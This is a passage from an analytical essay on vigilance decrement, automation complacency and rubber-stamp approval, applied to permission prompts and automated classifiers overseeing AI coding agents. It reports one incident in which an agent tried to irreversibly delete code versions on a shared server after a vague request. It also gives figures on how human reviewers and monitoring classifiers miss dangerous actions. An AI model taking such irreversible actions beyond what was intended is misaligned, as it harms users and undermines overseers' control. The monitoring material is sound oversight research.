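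The evidence from simpler signal detection measures is less consistent. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch for images that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest, and found a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify every image as short or long, so that they could identify failures to respond. They found a stricter criterion but no change in sensitivity. Missed responses also became more common, but did not explain the change in criterion.

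On balance, long monotonous watches seem to make people lapse more often and demand more evidence before reporting something. They probably do not usually make people worse at recognising what they look at. Only the lapses are clearly failures of attention, and rest will not necessarily make people accept weaker evidence again.

### Why attention gives way

Observers adopt the stricter criterion because they learn how rare the signals are. They often expect too many at first and report too freely, then adjust their reports to match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which strongly supports this explanation. A reviewer who becomes harder to alarm after fifty sound items may therefore have learned that problems are rare, rather than grown tired.

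The lapses are harder to explain. According to resource depletion theory, paying attention uses up a limited mental capacity that only rest restores. The theory fits the recovery after breaks and the steeper declines on more difficult tasks. It also fits the fact that people find the work hard. Participants in a study by Gyles and colleagues rated the mental effort of a 12-minute monitoring task at 80 out of 100 on average.

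The opposite theory holds that monitoring demands too little, so people respond automatically and their minds drift elsewhere. Its best evidence comes from complicated displays. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they still missed many signals. Off-task thoughts also become more common with time. Gyles and colleagues estimated an average lapse rate of about 6%, close to the 6.09% of occasions on which participants in an earlier study said their minds were elsewhere. But extra complexity does not reliably help. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal onward.

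Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that mental capacity stays the same while control over it weakens. People start out focused on the task, but a growing share of their attention drifts to their own thoughts. This would explain how a task can be both dull and exhausting, since much of the effort goes into not thinking about something else. It would also explain why a 30-second interruption might help, since even a pause too short for much rest could remind people of their goal.

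Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity cost theory holds that people's attention drifts because they could use it for something more valuable. In several experiments, people stayed more vigilant when good performance earned them a reward, which supports the theory. Even an important task can offer little reason to watch for one more minute if nothing has happened in the past hour, so the theory could also explain why the wartime radar crews' attention lapsed when few tasks could have mattered more.

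In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tried to test depletion against theories in which people divide their attention differently over time. They argue that if a resource is running out, telling people their scores might improve performance throughout but should not stop it declining. They showed 595 students a character about once a second for nine minutes and asked them to respond to zeros but not to Ds or backward Ds. Everyone had the same ten-second pauses, during which half the students saw their accuracy for the previous block.

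Sensitivity fell substantially in the group without scores (an effect size of 0.60) and hardly at all in the group that saw them. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, sensitivity fell in both groups, but much less among those who saw their scores. A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit. After seeing this result, the researchers ran a further analysis, which suggests that feedback mainly helps people who score lower on reasoning tests.

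These results are evidence against the simplest version of depletion, but they don't rule it out, because feedback might make people draw more heavily on a shrinking supply of attention. The results also don't show which of the other theories is right. The students who saw their scores did not report being more motivated, and Robison and colleagues lean towards the idea that people don't notice their own decline until they get feedback. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to account for all the findings, since each explains some of them and several causes can operate at once.

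### Rare faults and reliable machines

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment modelled on baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People also gave up sooner when tools were rare, on average in less time than they took to find a tool that was present.

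This failure of attention differs from a lapse. The searchers were looking, but they stopped before they had looked properly because they had learned from experience that there was probably nothing to find. Stopping early may also help explain the extra misses in the breast screening clinic, which Evans and colleagues attributed to rarity.

The rarity of targets can also change people's criterion for reporting one. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun asked people to spot rows in which one of six discs was slightly larger than the others, and varied how often such rows appeared from 2% to 36% of the time. Hits and false alarms both increased as targets became more common. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues tried a narrower range, from 10% to 20%, and found higher sensitivity when targets were more common, although detection still declined over time.

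When a machine usually works, faults are rare and people have a reason to look elsewhere. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a cockpit simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they were supposed to step in whenever it missed one. They caught about 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

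So participants could recognise the failures but lacked attention to spare from their other work. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that this effect, which researchers call automation complacency, appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

The word "complacency" implies that people check less than they should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that somebody with several jobs ought to check a reliable system less often, and will therefore miss some failures even when they check at a sensible rate. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often they should have checked, and then find that they checked less often. The same objection applies to blaming a busy programmer for missing an AI system's one mistake in a thousand.

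### From radar screens to code review

None of these experiments involved people reviewing code or office documents, and that work differs from the laboratory tasks in ways that affect the decline. Most laboratory signals vanish within a second or two, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that signals which remain visible produce no decline in detection. Reviewers can also reread a passage they have skimmed, and they usually set their own pace, while many experiments present 30 or 40 items a minute. National Academies Press reports that a faster pace tends to make the decline steeper.

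Reviewers also have to judge what something means, while participants in most vigilance experiments only have to notice whether a shape or sound has changed. Experiments with numbers and letters are somewhat closer to office work, and their results vary widely. In a 2019 study by Claypoole and colleagues, people did simple arithmetic on pairs of digits, and at most 2% of the pairs were targets. Detection fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Warm and colleagues found in 1984 that detection dropped over time when the rule for spotting a target was simple, but rose when the rule was more complex. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

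The cybersecurity experiment by Gyles and colleagues was fast-paced, but the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, and the uncertainty range included no change. Estimated lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials. On their own, the additional lapses and a change in how people guessed during lapses would have lowered the hit rate by about 1.4 points, but people also became better at judging the numbers, which would have raised it by about one point.

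The effect may have been small partly because a fifth of the sets of numbers were targets, far more than in the study by Claypoole and colleagues. The session also lasted only 12 minutes, so it cannot show what happens in an hour. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded 20 of their 200 participants for performing too poorly in at least one four-minute block. They did this to remove people who had misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions, but it could also have removed some whose attention collapsed.

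The claim that reviewers tire within minutes therefore has some basis in laboratory work, where detection on demanding tasks can start to fall in under five minutes, but it does not hold for monitoring in general. Nor does Mackworth's clock justify a 20-minute limit for code review. Permission prompts are probably closer to these laboratory tasks than long reviews are, because they are short, repetitive and rarely need a refusal, although they too stay on the screen until someone responds.

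Detections could fall over time for reasons other than tired reviewers. If programmers block fewer of an agent's commands late in a session, they may have stopped reading, they may have learned that the agent is usually right, or the commands may have become safer. An auditor could narrow down the cause by planting equally obvious errors early and late in the session.

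## Approving without reading, in offices and with AI agents

Anthropic has run a study of permission prompts that comes close to such a test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

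People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that now replaces most prompts blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to work out how often both blocked a command and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

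Keeping the human approval on top of the classifier would therefore have raised the catches from 937 to 943.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline that vigilance researchers find in the laboratory, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. They may also have concluded from 50 harmless prompts that the next one would be fine too.

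Fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, because even the early group approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of these people were not reading carefully even at the start.

Anthropic did not run a second session in which the testers knew what to look for, so nobody directly measured whether they could recognise the dangerous commands. If they could recognise 90% of the commands, they looked properly at about 15% of them, and if they could recognise only half, they looked properly at about 27%. Inattention remains the main explanation unless most testers could not recognise a dangerous command when they read one, which is hard to believe if the commands were as blatant as Anthropic says.

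The setting probably made people more careless than they would be at work. None of their own code was at risk, and someone whose own files are at risk may read more closely. But knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It built the classifier that did so well in the comparison, and it sells the coding agent, which gets more done when it doesn't stop for approval. The company says business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more code changes. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

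These doubts affect the size of the gap more than the finding about people. A different set of commands might have brought the classifier down to 80%, but only a very different study would have brought the testers up to that level.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

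The two percentages don't establish that, though it may be true. A user can reject a sound plan because they wanted something else. A plan also sets what the agent will do for the next hour, while most commands are routine steps such as running the tests. If far more plans than commands deserve rejection, a user who read both with equal care would reject far more plans. The planted command is much better evidence of reflex clicking.

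Many users silence permission prompts instead of answering them. Anthropic found that 62% had either switched the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. At least the record then shows accurately that these users gave up the check. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people have not yet silenced.

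Anthropic's other comparison comes from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs. Another weakness is that an AI model did the grading.

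### Insurance claims

Office workers approved things without reading them long before coding agents existed, and the consequences can be worse than lost files. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to identify claims to refuse, and company doctors signed the refusals. After an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, a lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the doctors signed them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files.

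Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* gives the main figures in the allegations: about 300,000 refusals over two months, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, and 60,000 refusals in a single month by one medical director. At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 claims take 20 hours, but at one minute each they would take 1,000 hours, more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month.

Cigna did not respond to Axios, but had previously called criticism of PxDx "biased" and "incomplete". Its health plans require a medical director to decide whether treatment is necessary, and Cigna argued in court that it had met this requirement because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument, writing that the plans' wording did not mean an algorithm could decide "so long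 as a medical director pushes the button".

His ruling, at the end of March 2025, let some of the plaintiffs go ahead with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's law on unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that he allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. At this stage a judge decides only whether the complaint is plausible, so the ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

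Doctors could presumably have judged most of these claims if they had opened the files. If the allegations are right, the wrong refusals that got through were failures of attention, but boredom may have had little to do with them. The procedure never required doctors to read the files, so a doctor who signed a thousand refusals at once had not grown tired of reading them.

Customers who appealed a refusal won about 80% of the time. That suggests a second look could change the outcome, but it doesn't mean 80% of all refusals were wrong, since people with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal.

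### Job centres in Poland and Sweden

In 2014, Poland's job centres introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, 2% had the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Staff could change the result, but by a widely repeated figure they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The usual explanations include lack of time and fear of supervisors.

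Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff so rarely objected to an algorithm's decisions. Staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, for reasons that included unclear policy, electronic surveillance and working conditions. Some worked around the system without openly correcting it, so the official number of overrides understates how often they disagreed.

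The Polish staff dealt with the jobseekers and could notice when a profile didn't fit, but nobody can verify a person's "employment potential" the way a programmer can verify what a command does. A staff member who has no time to think about a profile fails through lack of attention, whereas one who thinks it is wrong but leaves it in place has recognised the problem and not reported it.

Caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service overrule their algorithm much more often. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 decisions that 892 of them made about people registering as unemployed in 2022. The algorithm estimated how likely each person was to find work and recommended either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of all cases, and in 53.7% of those where the algorithm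 recommended a programme.

These figures probably include some departures that nobody decided on. Rambjer lacked a direct record of each assignment, so he inferred many from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker sent a jobseeker to a training course and the jobseeker never turned up, that could count as an override. Even so, the contrast with Poland is large, and caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, which shows that many of the departures were deliberate.

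The overrides did not help the jobseekers on average. Compared with always following the algorithm, the average amount of overriding was associated with a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in full-time employment within six months. After a year, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The caseworkers did know some things the algorithm didn't. Among people they kept out of job search assistance because those people already had some work or were about to start a job, the employment rate was 23.5 points higher than random selection would have given. Among those they kept out because they expected them to find work soon, it was 6.8 points higher. Rambjer suggests the caseworkers may have been trying to choose the people a programme would help most, and been bad at predicting this. That is partly a problem of comprehension, because a caseworker never sees how the same person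 would have fared without the programme. A high override rate therefore shows that people are making their own decisions, but not whether those decisions are better than the machine's.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

In hospital prescribing, software checks the person instead of the person checking the software. It alerts doctors when they order a drug that the patient is allergic to or that interacts badly with another prescription. Doctors can then change the order or override the alert, and they override many of these alerts.

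Doctors can usually judge drug alerts. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, or that the "allergy" in the record was an upset stomach. Overriding such an alert is good practice, but the click looks the same as one from a doctor who no longer reads alerts. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to check the patients' charts and work out which warnings mattered.

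### When skipping is reasonable

Checking takes effort, and if faults are rare enough the effort costs more than it saves. A simple model shows where the line falls. For the person doing the checking, looking at an item pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the item is faulty, *r* is again the chance that a checker who looks will recognise the fault, *L* is the checker's loss if the fault gets through, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *c* is $2.

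| Chance of a fault | Loss the checker bears | Expected saving for the checker | Worth $2 of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $40.00 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.80 | No |
| 5% | $20, with $980 falling on someone else | $0.80 | No |

With the full $1,000 at stake, the break-even point is a fault rate of 0.25%, or 1 item in 400. Below that rate, a checker can sensibly skip the check. Moray and Inagaki made the same point about operators with several jobs to do.

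In the third row, the faults are as common as in the first row and cost just as much, so everyone together would still gain $40 from a $2 check. But the checker would gain only 80 cents, so a self-interested checker won't check.

This row fits several of the cases above, in which the person approving had little to lose from a mistake. A wrongly refused insurance claim harms the patient, not the doctor who signed the refusal. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that profiling in Poland shut large numbers of unemployed people out of programmes and took away their right of appeal, so a mistake might never come back to the person who approved it. Anthropic's testers were working on a fictional project that wasn't their own.

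One way to change this is to make the people who run an AI system pay for the harm it does. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. In the model above, raising *L* from $20 to $40 would not lead the checker to check, because checking would save them only $1.60 for $2 of effort. *L* would have to exceed $50.

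The rarity of dangerous commands is a better excuse for skipping long reviews than short ones. For someone who earns $60 an hour, $2 is two minutes' work, but reading a short command takes about two seconds, or three cents' worth of time. With $1,000 at stake, reading is worthwhile even if only 1 command in 24,000 is dangerous. Saving time is therefore a weak reason for programmers who bear the loss themselves to skip reading, unless the interruption burdens them much more than the reading does.

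The average fault rate can also mislead. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and all of them are among the 2% that delete files or send data elsewhere. Then 5% of the commands in that group are dangerous. Spending two minutes checking every command would be a waste, but doing so for that group would be well worth the time.

Checkers rarely know *p*. They estimate it from the items they have seen, and a run of sound items is weaker evidence of a low *p* than it seems. If 1% of items are faulty, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain no faults. With the figures above, checking saves $8 for every $2 of effort at that fault rate, but a person who has just read 100 sound items might reasonably feel that checking was pointless.

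### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when faults are rarer, improving a machine could make people worse at overseeing it. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right choices.

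The recruiters charged their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They were randomly assigned to receive recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, about 75% of the time, or always, or to work without AI. The instructions included their AI's accuracy. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results come from the other 32.

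The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The table leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
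| Always right | 85% | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open noticeably more of the applicants' details, so they presumably spent the extra time thinking about what they had opened.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Those with the worse AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5). The gap is more convincing on the second measure, which weights right and wrong answers by confidence, but still borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking", but that description fits only the effect on time spent, not the effect on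 accuracy. It concludes that tools should be designed to keep people engaged, not that organizations should buy worse AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that recruiters using the better AI would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation without reading. The AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two AIs differed so little. They said that one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes".

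Dell'Acqua's mathematical model of falling asleep assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the answer right, so a lapse in effort does serious harm. But recruiters with no AI were right only 72% of the time, even though they had every reason to try. Because the AI's advice was more reliable than their own judgment, skipping the check was sensible on this task, and recruiters would have done better to skip it more often.

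Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found a drop in effort in a more recent experiment, where people checked facts online with help from an AI. Participants worked less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information.

### Paying people to watch a reliable machine

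Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that paying people to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to a summary in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Even when a person and an AI together would get the best results, a company might choose to delay adopting the AI, let it run unsupervised, or buy a less reliable one because people monitor it more closely.

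An employer usually sees only whether the finished work is correct. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for each correct item. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a worker who never checks anything still collects nearly all of the bonuses. Checking an item raises the chance that it is correct by only *p* × *r*, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is larger than *c* / (*p* × *r*).

With *r* at 0.8 and effort worth $2, the bonus must be at least $50 per item when 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, and at least $2,500 per item when 0.1% are. The company pays it on almost every item, including all those the AI got right. If each error costs the company $1 million and the error rate is 0.1%, a check is worth $800 to the company and takes the worker only $2 worth of effort, but the company won't pay $2,500 to get it.

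Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more sophisticated bonuses don't solve the problem. If workers care only about their average earnings and are paid in proportion to the number of correct results, the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Neither checking only a random sample of the work nor comparing workers with one another avoids this.

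Their proof assumes that pay can never be negative. Fining a worker $2,500 for each missed error would create the same incentive as the bonus and cost the employer almost nothing. But few people would accept a job on those terms, and fewer could pay a fine as large as a million-dollar loss.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers to catch them. If 2% of items contain a planted error, the worker's reason to look depends on that 2%, whether the AI is wrong once in a hundred times or once in a million. In the example, a bonus of just over $125 for each planted error caught is enough. Since the worker catches 80% of them, the employer pays about $2 per item on average, which is the cost of the effort.

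This works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from ordinary output. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers to resemble its natural mistakes, or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Their model also assumes that a worker who tries as hard as possible catches every error. If someone can't recognise the errors, a larger bonus makes them spend more time looking but doesn't help them catch more.

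## Getting people to check what they are able to check

To reduce attention failures, a designer should first remove checks that serve no purpose, then hand routine ones to software, and then choose which items still need a person. Breaks, feedback and bonuses should come after that, because they can only improve the checks that remain.

A check serves no purpose if an action can't cause harm, or if undoing the harm is easier than checking. In its automatic mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking for permission. It also edits files in the project folder without asking, because programmers track every change with version control software and can inspect or reverse an edit later.

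People who remove checks for themselves often remove too many. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A few had allowed every command, and many more had allowed programs such as Python, which can run any code. Someone who writes such a rule to stop prompts about one harmless script also stops prompts about harmful ones. The automatic mode ignores these broad rules.

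The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring approval at selected points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. But approvals aren't evidence of reliability if reviewers give them without checking the actions.

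### Asking about fewer actions

A person who has to review everything may catch less than one who reviews a selection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this could happen, using a model of a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request, and from the 65th onwards stops only 20%.

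Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, weighted towards hard-to-judge cases. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and only those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. An intermediate threshold worked best, because a low one exhausts the reviewer and a high one lets more of the dangerous actions run without review.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when sending everything |
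|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The result also depends on reviewers never recovering. If the reviewer in the second row recovered fully after every 25 requests, they would catch everything, and the safest policy would be to send every action to the reviewer. The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

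The mix of actions is also unusual, with two-thirds counted as dangerous because Turan includes everything that needs approval in that category. The filter therefore can't save the reviewer much work without letting dangerous actions through. In everyday coding, where most actions are harmless, a decent filter could remove most of the requests at much less risk. But teams will disagree about which requests to remove. When Turan had an AI model play reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

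The case for a filter doesn't depend on this fatigue curve. Suppose a filter passes 90% of dangerous actions to a reviewer, who catches 60% of those. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, about four times the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught when they had to answer every prompt. The 60% is invented, but with this filter, a reviewer who caught more than 15.1% of the dangerous actions they received would still beat the testers. If the reviewer were as inattentive as the testers, the overall catch rate would be 12.2%, slightly worse than with no filter.

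There is some reason to expect a filter to help reviewers notice dangerous actions. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the filter flags most of those along with 8.5% of the sound ones, the reviewer sees about 93 actions instead of 1,000, and roughly 1 in 10 is dangerous instead of 1 in 100. In the search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, an increase of that size in how often targets appeared nearly halved the share that people missed. Reading commands is a different task, but the effect is probably in the same direction.

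Blocking everything the filter flagged would have stopped 90% of the bad actions. Adding the reviewer reduced that to 54%, because the reviewer let through 40% of the bad actions the filter had caught. In exchange, the reviewer can approve the 84 sound actions that the filter flagged by mistake. That is worth having if a wrong refusal does serious harm, as with medical treatment, but worth much less if a coding agent can try something else.

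### Claude Code's automated reviewer

When Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action, it usually does so without asking the user. Its classifier, an AI model, checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside the organisation, weaken security, run untrusted code, or affect other people's work. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete versions on the shared server. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop this, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

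The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at more length. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and misses on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

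| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth, but it lets more dangerous actions through. A cautious company could instead have a person review the actions that the first stage flags. That person would read about one action in twelve, and would have to stop 89% of the dangerous ones among them to match the second stage's catch rate.

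After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent can't ask anyone, it stops instead. The person therefore gets involved after repeated blocks, which ought to make the prompts more worth reading. Anthropic gives no figures on how carefully people read them at that point.

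Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% involved serious harm under manual approval, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where a 7 might be deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. But these are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones. The classifier's percentage would also look lower if the flagging system picks up sessions in which the classifier blocked something.

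The earlier test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier had already checked these actions, so closer checking would not obviously help, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the instructions whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A user who stops to read the command has an advantage here because they know what they meant to allow.

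### Who checks the filter

Users usually find out when a filter wrongly blocks something, but there may be no sign for weeks that it has let something dangerous through. They will therefore complain mostly about false alarms, and a developer who responds only to complaints will keep loosening the filter.

Reviewing a random sample of the allowed actions can easily miss rare dangerous ones. If 1 allowed action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Planting known dangerous actions, with their effects disabled, is far more efficient. If the filter misses 11 out of 100 planted actions, its true miss rate on actions of that kind is probably between 6% and 19%. Software doesn't tire or learn to expect tests the way a person does, so the auditor can run thousands of them and repeat them after every update.

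Somebody other than the developer should choose at least some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of actions that the classifier had missed and withheld a second set. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the actions in the second set that it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second set is the better evidence because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to it. Apollo built all the cases to be hard, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

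Even a good test set leaves out what the user wanted. The user could fill that gap at the end of each session by checking a short list of only the irreversible actions that the filter allowed. This check would come too late to prevent the first mistake, but it would reveal misses that the developer can't see.

### Planting errors as a routine

Designers still have to keep people attentive to the checks that software can't take over. Airports do this partly through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. Under European Union rules, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold need extra training.

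In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted threat images. The system planted these images in 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to tell screeners apart. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

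Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, took 93 images per screener in the first six months. In the last six months it took 189, because most screeners scored so well that their scores differed little. If a low score has consequences for the screener, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images.

Those numbers make the method hard to copy. At the airport's rate of planting, a reviewer would have to check about 3,450 items to see 100 planted errors. A programmer who answers 100 permission prompts a day would take seven working weeks. Someone who reviews ten pieces of code a day would need well over a year, so a software company could measure a team this way but not an individual.

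Screeners who scored higher on the planted images also did better on the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners caught 79% of these attempts, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on the planted images were higher overall, however, so a screener who finds 90% of those will probably find a smaller share of real threats. Some of the improvement over the four years may also have come from seeing the same images again.

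Planted threats can look fake, too. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat was at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The effect on the overall score was small, as the researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without these images. A planted bug that doesn't match the style of the surrounding code could cause a similar bias.

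It is less certain whether planting faults makes people better at catching real ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which had a target. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 bags in which half had a target and people were told whether they had been right. The miss rate for rare targets fell to the rate for common ones, but false alarms rose. People had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling which bags had one. Two later experiments, with cervical cancer screeners and baggage screeners, did find higher sensitivity as well.

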